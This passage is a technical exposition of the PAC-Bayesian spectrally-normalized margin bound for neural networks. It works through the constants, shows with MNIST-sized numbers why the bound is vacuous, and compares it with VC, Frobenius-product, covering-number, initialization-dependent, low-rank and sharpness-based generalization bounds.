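and multiply each W_i by β/‖W_i‖₂. These factors multiply to 1, so the network computes the same function, and every layer now has spectral norm β. The product of the spectral norms does not change, and neither does any ratio ‖W_i‖_F/‖W_i‖₂. The final bound contains only these quantities, so a guarantee for the rescaled network is also one for the trained network. Nobody has to rescale the actual weights.

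Rescaling also tightens the bound. Suppose two layers have spectral norms 4 and 1, and each has a Frobenius norm equal to its spectral norm. Without rescaling, the KL divergence is proportional to (16 + 1) × (4 × (1/4 + 1))² = 425. After rescaling, both norms are 2 and the same expression is (4 + 4) × (4 × (1/2 + 1/2))² = 128. Shifting more of the scale from one layer to the other would increase the first number without limit but leave the network's predictions unchanged.

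From here on, W_i stands for the rescaled matrices.

### How large a Gaussian matrix is

The noise U_i in layer i is a matrix of at most h rows and h columns, whose entries are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. Tropp (2015), in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, gives a general inequality for sums of fixed matrices with independent Gaussian coefficients, which he had proved earlier in *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010). For a random matrix Z of this kind with d₁ rows and d₂ columns,

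$$\Pr\big[\|Z\|_2\ge t\big]\;\le\;(d_1+d_2)\,e^{-t^2/(2v)}$$

where v is the larger of the spectral norms of E[ZZᵀ] and E[ZᵀZ]. For a full-size noise matrix, each diagonal entry of U_iU_iᵀ is a sum of h squared Gaussians and averages hσ², while the other entries average zero. So v = hσ², and

$$\Pr\big[\|U_i\|_2> t\big]\;\le\;2h\,e^{-t^2/(2h\sigma^2)}$$

At least half of all draws must be good in every layer at once. If each of the d layers fails with probability at most 1/(2d), the chances of failure add up to at most 1/2. Setting the right side to 1/(2d) and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1/2, every layer's noise satisfies

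$$\|U_i\|_2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$$

For three layers of width 1,000 this threshold is about 137σ.

### Solving for the largest σ

When all the spectral norms equal β, the perturbation bound is eBβ^{d−1} Σ_i ‖U_i‖₂. On the good draws this is at most eBβ^{d−1}·dσ√(2h ln(4dh)), and σ must be small enough to keep it below γ/4.

However, β is known only after training, and the prior has the same σ as the noise. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore compute σ from a stand-in β̃, which they choose before seeing the data, and prove the bound for all networks whose β lies close to it, in the sense that |β − β̃| ≤ β/d. Since (1 + 1/d)^{d−1} ≤ e and (1 − 1/d)^{d−1} ≥ 1/e, the powers β^{d−1} and β̃^{d−1} then differ by a factor of at most e in either direction. Replacing β^{d−1} by e·β̃^{d−1}, which is at least as large, and solving for σ gives

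$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{42\,d\,B\,\tilde\beta^{\,d-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4hd)}}$$

The constant 42 is 4√2·e² ≈ 41.8, rounded up. The 4 comes from γ/4, the √2 from the Gaussian inequality, one factor of e from the perturbation bound and the other from using β̃ in place of β.

The perturbation bound holds only if ‖U_i‖₂ ≤ ‖W_i‖₂/d, which here means β/d, and the 2018 proof does not check this. Putting the value of σ into the threshold for the good draws shows that

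$$\|U_i\|_2\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{42\,dB\tilde\beta^{\,d-1}}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt2\,e\,\gamma}{42\,dB\beta^{d-1}}\;\approx\;\frac{0.092\,\gamma}{dB\beta^{d-1}}$$

This is at most β/d whenever β^d ≥ 0.092γ/B. If β^d < γ/(2B), every output has length below γ/2, so no two scores differ by γ or more. Every training example then counts as a margin error, and the bound is at least 1 whatever the KL divergence, so these networks need no further check. All other networks satisfy the condition with a factor of five to spare. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, do the same check for a related choice of noise and get β^d ≥ γ/(4eB), practically the same threshold.

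### The KL divergence and the grid

Substituting σ into |w|²/(2σ²) gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)=\frac{882\,B^2d^2\,h\ln(4dh)\,\tilde\beta^{\,2d-2}}{\gamma^2}\sum_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_F^2$$

where 882 is 42²/2. Write Λ for the product of all the spectral norms, and R for the sum of the ratios ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂² over the layers. If β̃ equals β, then β^{2d−2} is Λ²/β², and β² is ‖W_i‖₂² for every layer. So

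$$\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)=882\,\frac{B^2}{\gamma^2}\,d^2h\ln(4dh)\,\Lambda^2R$$

In this form the expression has the same value for the original and rescaled weights. Using a β̃ above β can increase it by a factor of at most e².

The bound must also cover every β that training might produce. As with the noise levels and values of γ, we fix a list of values β̃ in advance, each with its own prior, and split δ among them. The list can be finite because the bound holds trivially for extreme values of β. The margin loss is 1 when β is below (γ/(2B))^{1/d}, and the penalty exceeds 1 when β is above (γ√m/(2B))^{1/d}. Between these limits, every β must be within (1/d)(γ/(2B))^{1/d} of some β̃, which requires at most d·m^{1/(2d)} values.

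With three layers, B = γ = 1 and 60,000 examples, β has to lie between 0.79 and 4.97. The formula gives 19 values to cover this range, although 8 would be enough. Splitting δ 19 ways is equivalent to adding ln 19, about 2.9, to the KL divergence, which is negligible compared with the numbers below.

### The theorem

The result is Theorem 1 of Neyshabur and colleagues. For any γ > 0 and δ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every weight vector w, with its own Λ and R, satisfies

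$$L_0(f_w)\;\le\;\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+\mathcal O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\Lambda^2R\,B^2d^2h\ln(dh)+\ln\frac{dm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2m}}\right)$$

The symbol 𝒪 hides a constant that does not depend on the network or the data. Each factor goes back to one step of the proof:

| Factor | Origin |
|---|---|
| B²/γ² | The noise may move a score by at most γ/4, on inputs of length up to B |
| Λ² | The perturbation bound, squared because the KL divergence varies as 1/σ² |
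| d² | The perturbation bound adds the errors of d layers |
| h ln(dh) | The inequality for Gaussian matrices, applied to d layers at once |
| R | The squared length of the weight vector, after rescaling |
| ln(dm/δ) | The PAC-Bayes theorem, plus the grid for β |

The ratios in R are often called stable ranks, and each lies between 1 and h. A network whose layers act mainly along a few directions therefore has a smaller bound than one with the same spectral norms whose layers act about equally in all directions.

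The printed formula has a small flaw in that it divides ln(dm/δ) by γ² along with everything else. The margin lemma divides this term only by m − 1, and the extra division by γ² is harmless only when γ is at most 1. If it were allowed for larger γ, multiplying the last weight matrix and γ by the same large number would make the dependence on δ disappear.

### Putting numbers in

The theorem omits its constants, but the proof supplies them. With N values on the grid, the full bound is

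$$L_0(f_w)\;\le\;\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{6mN}{\delta}}{m-1}}$$

With m = 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set, and δ = 0.05, the penalty is below 1 only if the numerator is below 59,999/16, or about 3,750. The logarithm contributes 16 to the numerator without the grid and 19 with it, so the KL divergence must be below about 3,700.

Now take three weight matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 with spectral norm 2 and squared Frobenius norm 1,000, and let B = γ = 1. These are roughly the norms of the random Gaussian matrices described earlier. With β̃ = β = 2,

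$$\mathrm{KL}=882\times 9\times 1{,}000\times 9.39\times 16\times 3{,}000\approx 3.6\times10^{12}$$

where 9.39 is ln(12,000), 16 is β⁴, and 3,000 is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms. The penalty is about 31,000. For it to fall below 1, the training set would need some 57 trillion examples.

This number follows from the size of σ, which is 0.00002, while a typical weight in these matrices is about 0.032, some 1,500 times larger. The prior has the same standard deviation as the noise, so a typical weight lies about 1,500 standard deviations from the prior's centre. Each weight adds half the square of that distance, about 1.2 million, to the KL divergence, and there are three million weights.

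In a mild case, all the spectral and Frobenius norms are 1, so every matrix has rank one. The KL divergence is then 882 × 9 × 1,000 × 9.39 × 3, about 2.2 × 10⁸, and the penalty with 60,000 examples is about 244. It would take about 3.6 billion examples to bring the bound below 1.

Smaller weights cannot help much. If any training example has a margin above γ, two scores differ by more than γ, so the output is longer than γ/√2. Hence B times the product of the spectral norms exceeds γ/√2. Every stable rank is at least 1, so when β̃ = β the KL divergence is more than

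$$441\,d^3\,h\ln(4dh)$$

For the smallest network with two layers and two classes, d = h = 2, this is about 19,600. The smallest β̃ allowed in the proof for such a network, β/2, reduces it to 4,900, which is still above the limit of 3,700. Greater depth or width increases the value, so with these constants and 60,000 examples the bound is vacuous for every network of two or more layers, whatever its weights.

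Neyshabur and colleagues did not present their theorem as a way to get usable numerical bounds. In the 2018 version, their introduction describes the numerically computed bounds of Dziugaite and Roy as much tighter than both their own and that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, and calls Dziugaite and Roy's result more computational in nature. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since Dziugaite and Roy bounded the error of a randomised network while Theorem 1 covers the trained network itself. But the margin lemma adds a factor of only about √2 for this difference, which is far too small to explain a penalty of 31,000.

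### Which steps lose the most

The network with spectral norms of 2 also shows how much each step of the proof loosens the bound. Each row below changes one step and keeps the changes from the rows above.

| Change | KL divergence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None: the proof as published | 3.6 × 10¹² | 31,000 |
| Smallest constants in the margin lemma | 3.6 × 10¹² | 5,500 |
| Finer grid for β | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 2,000 |
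| Perturbation bound without rounding | 6.6 × 10¹⁰ | 740 |
| Sharper bound for Gaussian matrices | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 350 |
| Prior wider than the noise | 1.4 × 10⁷ | 11 |

The first change uses the tighter PAC-Bayes theorem and the symmetric set of good draws described earlier. It raises the limit on the KL divergence from about 3,700 to about 120,000 without changing the divergence itself.

A finer grid removes the factor of e that came from using β̃ in place of β. A grid of fewer than 400 values matches β^{d−1} to within 1%. This reduces the KL divergence by a factor of about 7, while the extra grid values add only about 6 to it. Leaving the perturbation bound in its unrounded product form reduces the KL divergence by nearly the same factor again, because the changes to the weights are tiny here and a number close to 1 could replace the constant e.

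The Gaussian inequality is loose because it covers every kind of Gaussian sum, including some for which its logarithm is necessary. Tropp notes that for a matrix of independent Gaussian entries the logarithm "does not belong". The expected spectral norm of such a matrix is at most σ(√d₁ + √d₂), which is accurate for large matrices. With h = 1,000 this is about 63σ, but Tropp's inequality is uninformative below 123σ because its bound on the probability exceeds 1 there.

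The norm also stays close to its average, with fluctuations of order σ. Pitas, Vandergheynst and Davies (2018), in *PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds for Convolutional Neural Networks*, use an inequality of this kind,

$$\Pr\big[\|U\|_2\ge\sigma(2\sqrt h+t)\big]\;\le\;e^{-t^2/2}$$

which lowers the threshold for the good draws from 137σ to 65σ. The KL divergence falls by a factor of more than 4, and the logarithm of the width disappears from the bound. Even so, the older threshold is still in use. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), which applies the method to language models that act as judges, has the same σ√(2h ln(4dh)), followed by the same grid and union bound.

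Yi and colleagues also avoid the logarithm, but by controlling the length of the whole noise vector instead of the spectral norm of each matrix. When the noise is independent in every weight, though, this length corresponds to the Frobenius norm, which is about σh for a full-size matrix. So their bound for ordinary dense layers has h² where Theorem 1 has h ln(dh). They describe their bound as tighter for deep networks and looser for wide ones.

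The last row of the table changes a choice that looks innocent. In his thesis, Neyshabur first writes separate standard deviations for the prior and the noise, and then sets them equal to compute the KL divergence. Suppose instead that the noise keeps its σ while the prior may be wider. For n weights in total, the best prior variance is σ² + |w|²/n, and with it the general formula for two Gaussians reduces to

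$$\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)=\frac n2\,\ln\Big(1+\frac{|w|^2}{n\sigma^2}\Big)$$

This is never larger than |w|²/(2σ²), because ln(1 + z) ≤ z. The two are close when the noise is larger than the typical weight, and far apart when it is much smaller. In the published calculation, where a typical weight is 1,500 times the noise, the wider prior cuts the price of a weight from 1.2 million to about 7. That change alone would bring the penalty from 31,000 down to 77. (The prior's width now depends on |w|, so it needs a grid of its own, which again adds only a few units.)

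The formula now depends on n again. Equal variances keep the number of weights out of Theorem 1, but for weights like these they give a much larger KL term than setting a variance for each weight separately. Consistent with this, Pitas and colleagues concede that their bound, despite its sharper treatment of the noise, is still worse than naive parameter counting on real trained networks.

The looseness that remains after these repairs comes from worst cases built into the argument. The perturbation bound has to hold for the worst input and assumes that the errors of all the layers add up in the same direction. For one fixed input and small noise, the change in a single score is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of at most σBβ^{d−1}√d, because the layers' noises are independent and partly cancel. The bound instead allows for a change of 65dσBβ^{d−1}, which in the example is 113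 times that standard deviation. Even allowing for three standard deviations, σ could be almost 40 times larger on this estimate. The factors of β are also worst cases, as with the ten random layers discussed earlier, and here they multiply the KL divergence by another 16.

A better estimate of how much noise the network tolerates would still not bring the bound below 1 in this example. With three million weights, the formula with the wider prior falls below 120,000 only if σ is about 3.5 times the size of a typical weight. Noise of that size would have a spectral norm of about 7 in every layer, compared with 2 for the weights, and would overwhelm the network's signal. Getting the bound below 1 for such a network requires different distributions, for instance a prior centred at the initial weights or noise that is larger in some directions than in others.

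## Choosing among the norm-based bounds

Theorem 1 is one of several bounds that put norms in place of the number of weights. With the constants from its proof and 60,000 examples it is vacuous for every network, so a useful comparison with its rivals concerns how each bound grows with depth, width and the weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, all of them have the form

$$L_0(f_w)\;\le\;\hat L_\gamma(f_w)+\sqrt{\frac{C}{m}}$$

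so C is roughly the number of training examples at which the bound starts to carry information. For Theorem 1,

$$C=\frac{B^2}{\gamma^2}\,\Lambda^2\,d^2h\,R$$

where Λ is again the product of the spectral norms and R the sum of the stable ranks ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖₂². If every layer has the same stable rank s, then R = ds and C = (BΛ/γ)²·d³hs.

### Counting parameters

The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines in the plane can separate any three non-collinear points however they are labelled, but this is not true of any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3 (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018, *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*).

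For ReLU networks, Neyshabur and colleagues use a 2017 result by Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian, which puts the VC dimension at the number of weights, about dh², times the depth. Hence

$$C=d^2h^2$$

The upper limit comes from counting labellings. With the inputs fixed, each score is a piecewise polynomial in the weights, of degree at most d. Counting the sign patterns of these polynomials layer by layer shows that the network can label m inputs in at most about m^(d²h²) ways, so it can produce all 2^m labellings only if m is at most about d²h², up to a logarithmic factor. This C does not depend on the margin or on any norm.

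### Products of Frobenius norms

The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its members can fit random labels. Each training input gets a random sign, and the complexity is the highest correlation between any member's scores and the signs, averaged over all choices of signs. The test error is at most the training loss plus twice this complexity, plus a small term that depends on δ.

For linear predictors w·x with |w| ≤ α, the best w points along the sum of the randomly signed inputs. The random signs make the inputs partly cancel, so the sum has length at most about B√m on average instead of Bm. The complexity is therefore at most αB/√m, and allowing for the margin gives C = α²B²/γ², which does not depend on the number of weights.

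Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended this kind of argument to deep networks by peeling off one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the complexity by its norm and by a factor of 2 for the ReLU. With Frobenius norms, the result, as Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) state it in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, is

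$$C=\frac{B^2}{\gamma^2}\prod_{i=1}^d 4\,\|W_i\|_F^2$$

The bound no longer depends on the width, but the factors of 4 alone multiply to about a million for ten layers. The 2015 paper also shows why the Frobenius norm is a natural choice. Limiting the sum of the pth powers of all the weights controls capacity independently of the network's size only if p is at most 2, and the Frobenius norm is the case p = 2.

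Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced 4^d to d:

$$C=\frac{B^2}{\gamma^2}\,d\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_F^2$$

Peeling off the layers inside an exponential function and taking the logarithm at the end turns each layer's factor of 2 into an added ln 2. The bound still contains the product of the squared Frobenius norms, which equals Λ² times the product of the stable ranks. If every layer has stable rank s, then C = (BΛ/γ)²·d·s^d, which is still exponential in depth unless s is close to 1.

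Under further assumptions, Golowich and colleagues also remove the dependence on d. If the product of the Frobenius norms is limited and the product of the spectral norms is not tiny, a very deep network must have an early layer whose two norms nearly agree, so its matrix is close to rank one. If an exact rank-one matrix replaces it, the layer's output is a single number times a fixed vector. The later layers together then compute a function of one number, which adds little complexity at any depth. *On the Study of Sample Complexity for Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) describes the result as a bound that uses only the complexity of the first r layers. The replacement introduces an error, and Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, point out that a bound of this kind falls more slowly than 1/√m.

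### Covering numbers and the (2,1) norm

The closest rival to Theorem 1 appeared a few weeks before it. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, also multiply only the spectral norms across layers and add up everything else:

$$C=\frac{B^2}{\gamma^2}\,\Lambda^2\Bigg(\sum_{i=1}^d\Big(\frac{\|W_i\|_{2,1}}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Bigg)^3$$

Here ‖W‖_{2,1} is the sum of the Euclidean norms of the rows of W, and each row holds the incoming weights of one unit. The first version of the paper used ‖W‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all entries, which is never smaller and can be √h times larger.

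The proof uses a cover, a finite list of networks such that every network in the class has nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list. The logarithm of the list's length limits the Rademacher complexity. For a single layer, the proof approximates the weight matrix by an average of k matrices from a set of 2h² simple matrices. The error shrinks as 1/√k, and there are at most (2h²)^k such averages, so the logarithm of the list's length grows as the squared ratio of the (2,1) norm to the allowed error.

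An error in one layer grows by at most the product of the spectral norms of the layers after it. If a_i is ‖W_i‖_{2,1}/‖W_i‖₂ and ε_i is the share of the total error allowed in layer i, then the logarithm of the list's length is proportional to Σ a_i²/ε_i². For a fixed total error, this sum is smallest when ε_i is proportional to a_i^{2/3}, which gives the exponents in the formula.

The theorem has practical advantages over Theorem 1 because it holds for every margin level γ at once, so no grid over γ is needed, and because it uses the root-mean-square length of the training inputs instead of the largest possible length B.

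Bartlett and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the only restriction on a class of ReLU networks is that the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most Λ, the class has Rademacher complexity at least a constant times BΛ/√m for inputs of length B. No argument can therefore remove Λ from a bound for that class. The lower bound does not include the (2,1) norm or the depth, so it does not settle whether those factors are necessary.

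### What structure the bounds require

Neyshabur and colleagues compare their theorem with the VC bound in the most favourable case, where BΛ/γ is about 1. (It cannot be much smaller, because no margin would then exceed γ.) With equal layers, Theorem 1 has d³hs against d²h² for the VC bound, so it is smaller only if s is below h/d, or equivalently

$$\|W_i\|_F<\sqrt{h/d}\;\|W_i\|_2$$

This condition rules out any full-size matrix that stretches all directions about equally, since the ratio of its Frobenius norm to its spectral norm is close to √h. The (2,1) bound is smaller than the VC bound if ‖W_i‖_{2,1} is below (h/√d)·‖W_i‖₂.

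The table gives C for three kinds of weight matrix in a network with ten layers of width 1,000, taking BΛ/γ = 1. For this network, s must be below 100. A random Gaussian matrix has a stable rank of about h/4 = 250. A dense matrix of rank 10 stretches ten directions equally and removes all others, and its entries are spread evenly over the rows and columns. A selecting matrix copies ten of its 1,000 inputs and drops the rest, so it also has rank 10, but only ten of its rows are nonzero.

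| Bound | C for equal layers | Random | Dense, rank 10 | Selecting, rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | d²h² | 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Frobenius product, 2015 | 4^d·s^d | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| Frobenius product, improved | d·s^d | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Covering, ℓ₁ norm | d³‖W‖₁²/‖W‖₂² | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 6 × 10⁹ | 10⁵ |
| Theorem 1 | d³hs | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 10⁷ | 10⁷ |
| Covering, (2,1) norm | d³‖W‖²_{2,1}/‖W‖₂² | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 10⁷ | 10⁵ |

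For random layers, Theorem 1 gives 2.5 times the parameter count. The ratio is d/4, so Theorem 1 would give slightly less than the parameter count at three layers and more from five layers on. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that a norm-based bound can improve on the VC bound only if the weights have some degenerate structure, such as low rank, many similar units or rows that are nearly zero. With ten random layers, the gap described earlier between the product of the spectral norms and the typical stretch also makes (BΛ/γ)² at least about a million. This factor multiplies every row of the table except the first, but its size does not show up under the favourable assumption.

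The row for the ℓ₁ norm shows why the two 2017 bounds at first seemed to suit different networks. The Theorem 1 bound was far smaller for dense weights, the two were similar when each unit had a few significant weights, and the ℓ₁ bound was smaller for extremely sparse matrices. Replacing the ℓ₁ norm with the (2,1) norm removed the disadvantage for dense weights, because the (2,1) norm is never more than √h·‖W‖_F.

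The improved Frobenius product bound is smaller than the bound in Theorem 1 when s^{d−1} is below d²h. This always holds for two layers, since s is at most h. At width 1,000, s must be below about 95 for three layers and 3.6 for ten, so the Frobenius bound suits shallow networks or layers of nearly rank one.

Even when all the stable ranks are 1, Theorem 1 and both covering bounds contain d³, so they are vacuous once the depth d reaches the cube root of m, which is about 39 layers for 60,000 examples.

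### What the PAC-Bayes proof still offers

After the (2,1) version appeared, Neyshabur and colleagues added to their own paper that it is always better than their bound. Bartlett and colleagues derive Theorem 1 from their result, up to logarithms, in two steps. They replace ‖W_i‖_{2,1} by the larger √h·‖W_i‖_F, and then use the inequality

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d a_i^{2/3}\Big)^3\le d^2\sum_{i=1}^d a_i^2$$

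The first step is tight when all units in a layer have incoming weights of the same length, and the second is tight when all layers have the same a_i. In experiments with true and random labels, switching between the ℓ₁, (2,1) and Frobenius norms made a negligible difference.

Theorem 1 is therefore no longer the bound to choose for its numerical value. Its proof is still useful because it is short and allows other choices of prior and noise, which Neyshabur and colleagues hoped others would use to tighten the bound.

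Giving each layer its own noise is a simple example. If layer i has noise of size σ_i, the KL divergence is Σ‖W_i‖_F²/(2σ_i²), and the perturbation bound limits Σσ_i. This is the same minimisation as in the covering proof, so the best σ_i is proportional to ‖W_i‖_F^{2/3}, and the factor d²R becomes

$$\Bigg(\sum_{i=1}^d\Big(\frac{\|W_i\|_F}{\|W_i\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Bigg)^3$$

If one of ten layers has a stable rank of 900 and the other nine have a stable rank of 1, the factor falls from 90,900 to about 6,500. Each σ_i now needs its own grid, which adds only a term proportional to d, up to logarithms, to the KL divergence. The remaining difference from the covering bound is that this bound has √h·‖W_i‖_F in place of ‖W_i‖_{2,1}.

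### Measuring weights from their initial values

Another use of this freedom is to move the centre of the prior. Training starts from random weights that someone draws without looking at the data, so the prior may be a Gaussian centred at those weights, w⁰, instead of at zero. The KL divergence becomes |w − w⁰|²/(2σ²), and the sum R becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|W_i-W_i^0\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}$$

The rescaling step would now move the centre of the prior by an amount that depends on the trained weights. To avoid this, one can leave the weights unscaled and make each layer's noise proportional to the layer's spectral norm, taken from a grid. Bartlett and colleagues allow the same change by subtracting fixed reference matrices from the weights inside the (2,1) norm. For a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, they suggest the identity matrix as the reference.

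The gain depends on how far training moves the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, proposed that gradient descent implicitly keeps this distance small, and that it does not grow with the width. A random initial matrix of width h has a Frobenius norm of about √h, so measuring from zero makes the penalty of Theorem 1 grow in proportion to h. If the distance is constant, the penalty grows only as √h. At width 1,000 this is a saving of a factor of about 30. (The distance does grow with the number of training examples, which weakens the bound as m increases.)

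The remaining √h comes from the spectral norm of the noise, and it makes the bound vacuous once the width exceeds the number of examples. Nagarajan proves a width-independent bound for linear networks in his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), and asks whether one exists for nonlinear networks whose weights stay near their initial values. He also leaves open why training keeps the weights near those values.

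Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, prove a bound that is fully independent of network size for networks with one hidden layer and a nonzero starting point, provided that the activation function is smooth, which excludes ReLU. They also show that a size-independent bound can be of little practical use. For one class of linear predictors with vector outputs, if the Frobenius norm measured from zero is at most b, the number of examples needed for accuracy ε is independent of the dimensions but is about 2 to the power (b/ε)², and they prove a matching lower bound. With b = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10³⁰ examples.

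### Networks with one hidden layer

Better results exist for a network Vφ(Wx) with one hidden layer of h units. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018), Neyshabur and other co-workers assign two numbers to each hidden unit. A unit's capacity is the distance its incoming weights moved from their initial values, and its impact is the norm of its outgoing weight vector. In their experiments, both numbers fell faster than 1/√h as the network widened, so the total distance ‖W − W⁰‖_F and the norm ‖V‖_F shrank with width, as the test error did.

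By treating the units separately, they obtain a bound which, for inputs of length 1 and a fixed number of classes, reads

$$\sqrt C=\frac{\|V\|_F}{\gamma}\big(\|W^0\|_2+\|W-W^0\|_F\big)+\sqrt h$$

This bound only adds √h, whereas Theorem 1 with a prior centred at the initial weights multiplies the distance from those weights by √h. The Rademacher complexity also has a proven lower bound. For initial weights of zero and inputs of length 1, it is a constant times 1/√m times the sum, over the units, of capacity times impact. This matches the main term of the upper bound when capacity and impact are proportional across units.

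The additive √h term still matters for very wide networks. With 262,144 hidden units and 13,007 examples, √(h/m) is about 4.5, so the bound is vacuous even if the weights stay at their initial values.

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, remove this term and leave only a logarithm of the width. For a network with one output they replace the product of the two Frobenius norms by the path-norm from initialisation,

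$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^h|v_j|\,\big|w_j-w_j^0\big|_2$$

where w_j and v_j are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit j. This is never larger than ‖V‖_F·‖W − W⁰‖_F. If every outgoing weight is 1/√h and only one unit has moved, it is √h times smaller. The proof divides each unit's change in output by the distance its weights moved, sorts those distances into bands that double in size, and takes the worst case over all units and bands. A maximum over h units costs only about ln h. Their bound also has a term for the network's activations at initialisation. It applies to any Lipschitz activation, including ReLU, and a lower bound matches it up to a logarithm.

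Lei and Xie then computed their bound and its rivals with all constants included. They trained ReLU networks to distinguish 1s from 7s on 13,007 MNIST images, with widths from 64 to 262,144, and aeroplanes from cars on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, with widths up to 131,072. Only their bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks. The widest MNIST network has more than 200 million weights, so a norm-based bound can be non-vacuous even for a very large fixed network. However, the tasks are easy, and a value below 1 is a modest standard because random guessing already gives an error of 0.5 on two balanced classes. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer.

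### Low-rank layers

For deeper networks, recent work uses the observation that training with weight decay tends to produce weight matrices of approximately low rank. Ledent and colleagues prove a bound that, for layers of rank r, has

$$C=d^2hr$$

This is a parameter count in which each layer has about hr parameters instead of h². For the rank-10 matrices in the table it gives 10⁶, a tenth of the value from Theorem 1. The product of spectral norms now appears only inside logarithms, so a large value of BΛ/γ increases the bound only slightly.

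Trained matrices usually have many stretching factors that are small but not exactly zero. Ledent and colleagues therefore split each matrix at a threshold. They count the parameters of the part with the large factors, which has low rank, and apply a norm-based bound to the part with the small factors, which has a small Frobenius norm. With the best threshold, the bound depends on the sum of the pth powers of the stretching factors, which is the rank at p = 0 and the squared Frobenius norm at p = 2. The power of BΛ/γ in C rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 2, compared with 2 in Theorem 1. One may choose p for each layer after training.

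An earlier 2025 bound by Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio also uses the rank, but it contains a constant raised to the power of the depth. Ledent and colleagues estimate that this constant is at least 11, so for ten layers it multiplies the penalty by at least about 26 billion. Pinto and co-workers conjecture that a more careful proof would remove it.

Ledent and colleagues compared the bounds on MNIST, using networks with three nonlinear hidden layers of 300 to 700 units. Their own bound grew more slowly with width than the others, while the accuracy and the generalisation gap stayed constant. They had encouraged low rank by placing four linear layers before each nonlinear one and by using the strongest weight decay that kept accuracy at 0.9 or more. They plotted only the main term of each bound, without constants or logarithms, so the curves show how fast each bound grows, not the error rate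 it guarantees. They concede that their bounds are vacuous for large networks without aggressive optimisation, and that smaller layers do not always have low rank.

Their bound usually works better with reference matrices of zero than with the initial weights. A random initial matrix has full rank, so subtracting it from a low-rank trained matrix destroys the low-rank structure that the bound uses. The choice of bound therefore depends on how the network was trained. Strong weight decay shrinks the contribution of the initial weights, which favours a bound based on rank. A bound based on distance from initialisation is better suited to short training without weight decay, because the network stays close to its starting point.

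## Replacing worst-case norms by stability measured on the data

Theorem 1 and competing bounds depend on the largest effect that a network's weight matrices could have on any input. The alternative is to measure the trained network's stability by adding noise to its weights and recording how much its scores change on the training examples. The scores usually change far less than the product of the spectral norms allows. But stability on the training examples does not by itself imply stability on new ones, so a guarantee for the trained network needs a further argument.

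### Sharpness depends on scale

In 2016 Keskar and co-workers proposed that sharpness distinguishes networks that generalise well from those that do not. They measured it as the largest rise in training loss when each weight w_i moves by at most α(|w_i| + 1), for a small α. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli, McAllester and Srebro objected that this quantity depends on the scale of the weights, which can change without affecting any prediction.

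A network with two layers of one unit each, both weights equal to 1, outputs 1 on the input 1. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 on each weight moves this output by about 0.14. Multiplying the first weight by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the same noise then moves the output by about 1.0, so the network looks seven times sharper. Multiplying both original weights by 10 instead raises the output to 100, and the noise moves it by only 1.4% of its size, compared with 14% before, so the network looks ten times flatter.

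Adding a norm corrects for scaling all the weights by the same factor. At σ = 0.1, the KL divergence |w|²/(2σ²) is 100 for the weights (1, 1) and 10,000 for (10, 10). Increasing σ to 1 for the larger weights restores the relative movement of 14% and the KL divergence of 100.

Shifting scale between layers is harder to handle, because with equal noise in both layers the KL divergence for the weights (10, 0.1) is 5,000. The combination of sharpness and norm stays the same only if the noise in each layer scales with that layer's weights. Here, noise of 1 and 0.01 again gives a sharpness of 0.14 and a KL divergence of 100. For PAC-Bayes bounds on ReLU networks, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) instead proposes either searching for the rescaling with the smallest bound or stating the bound in a representation that rescaling does not affect.

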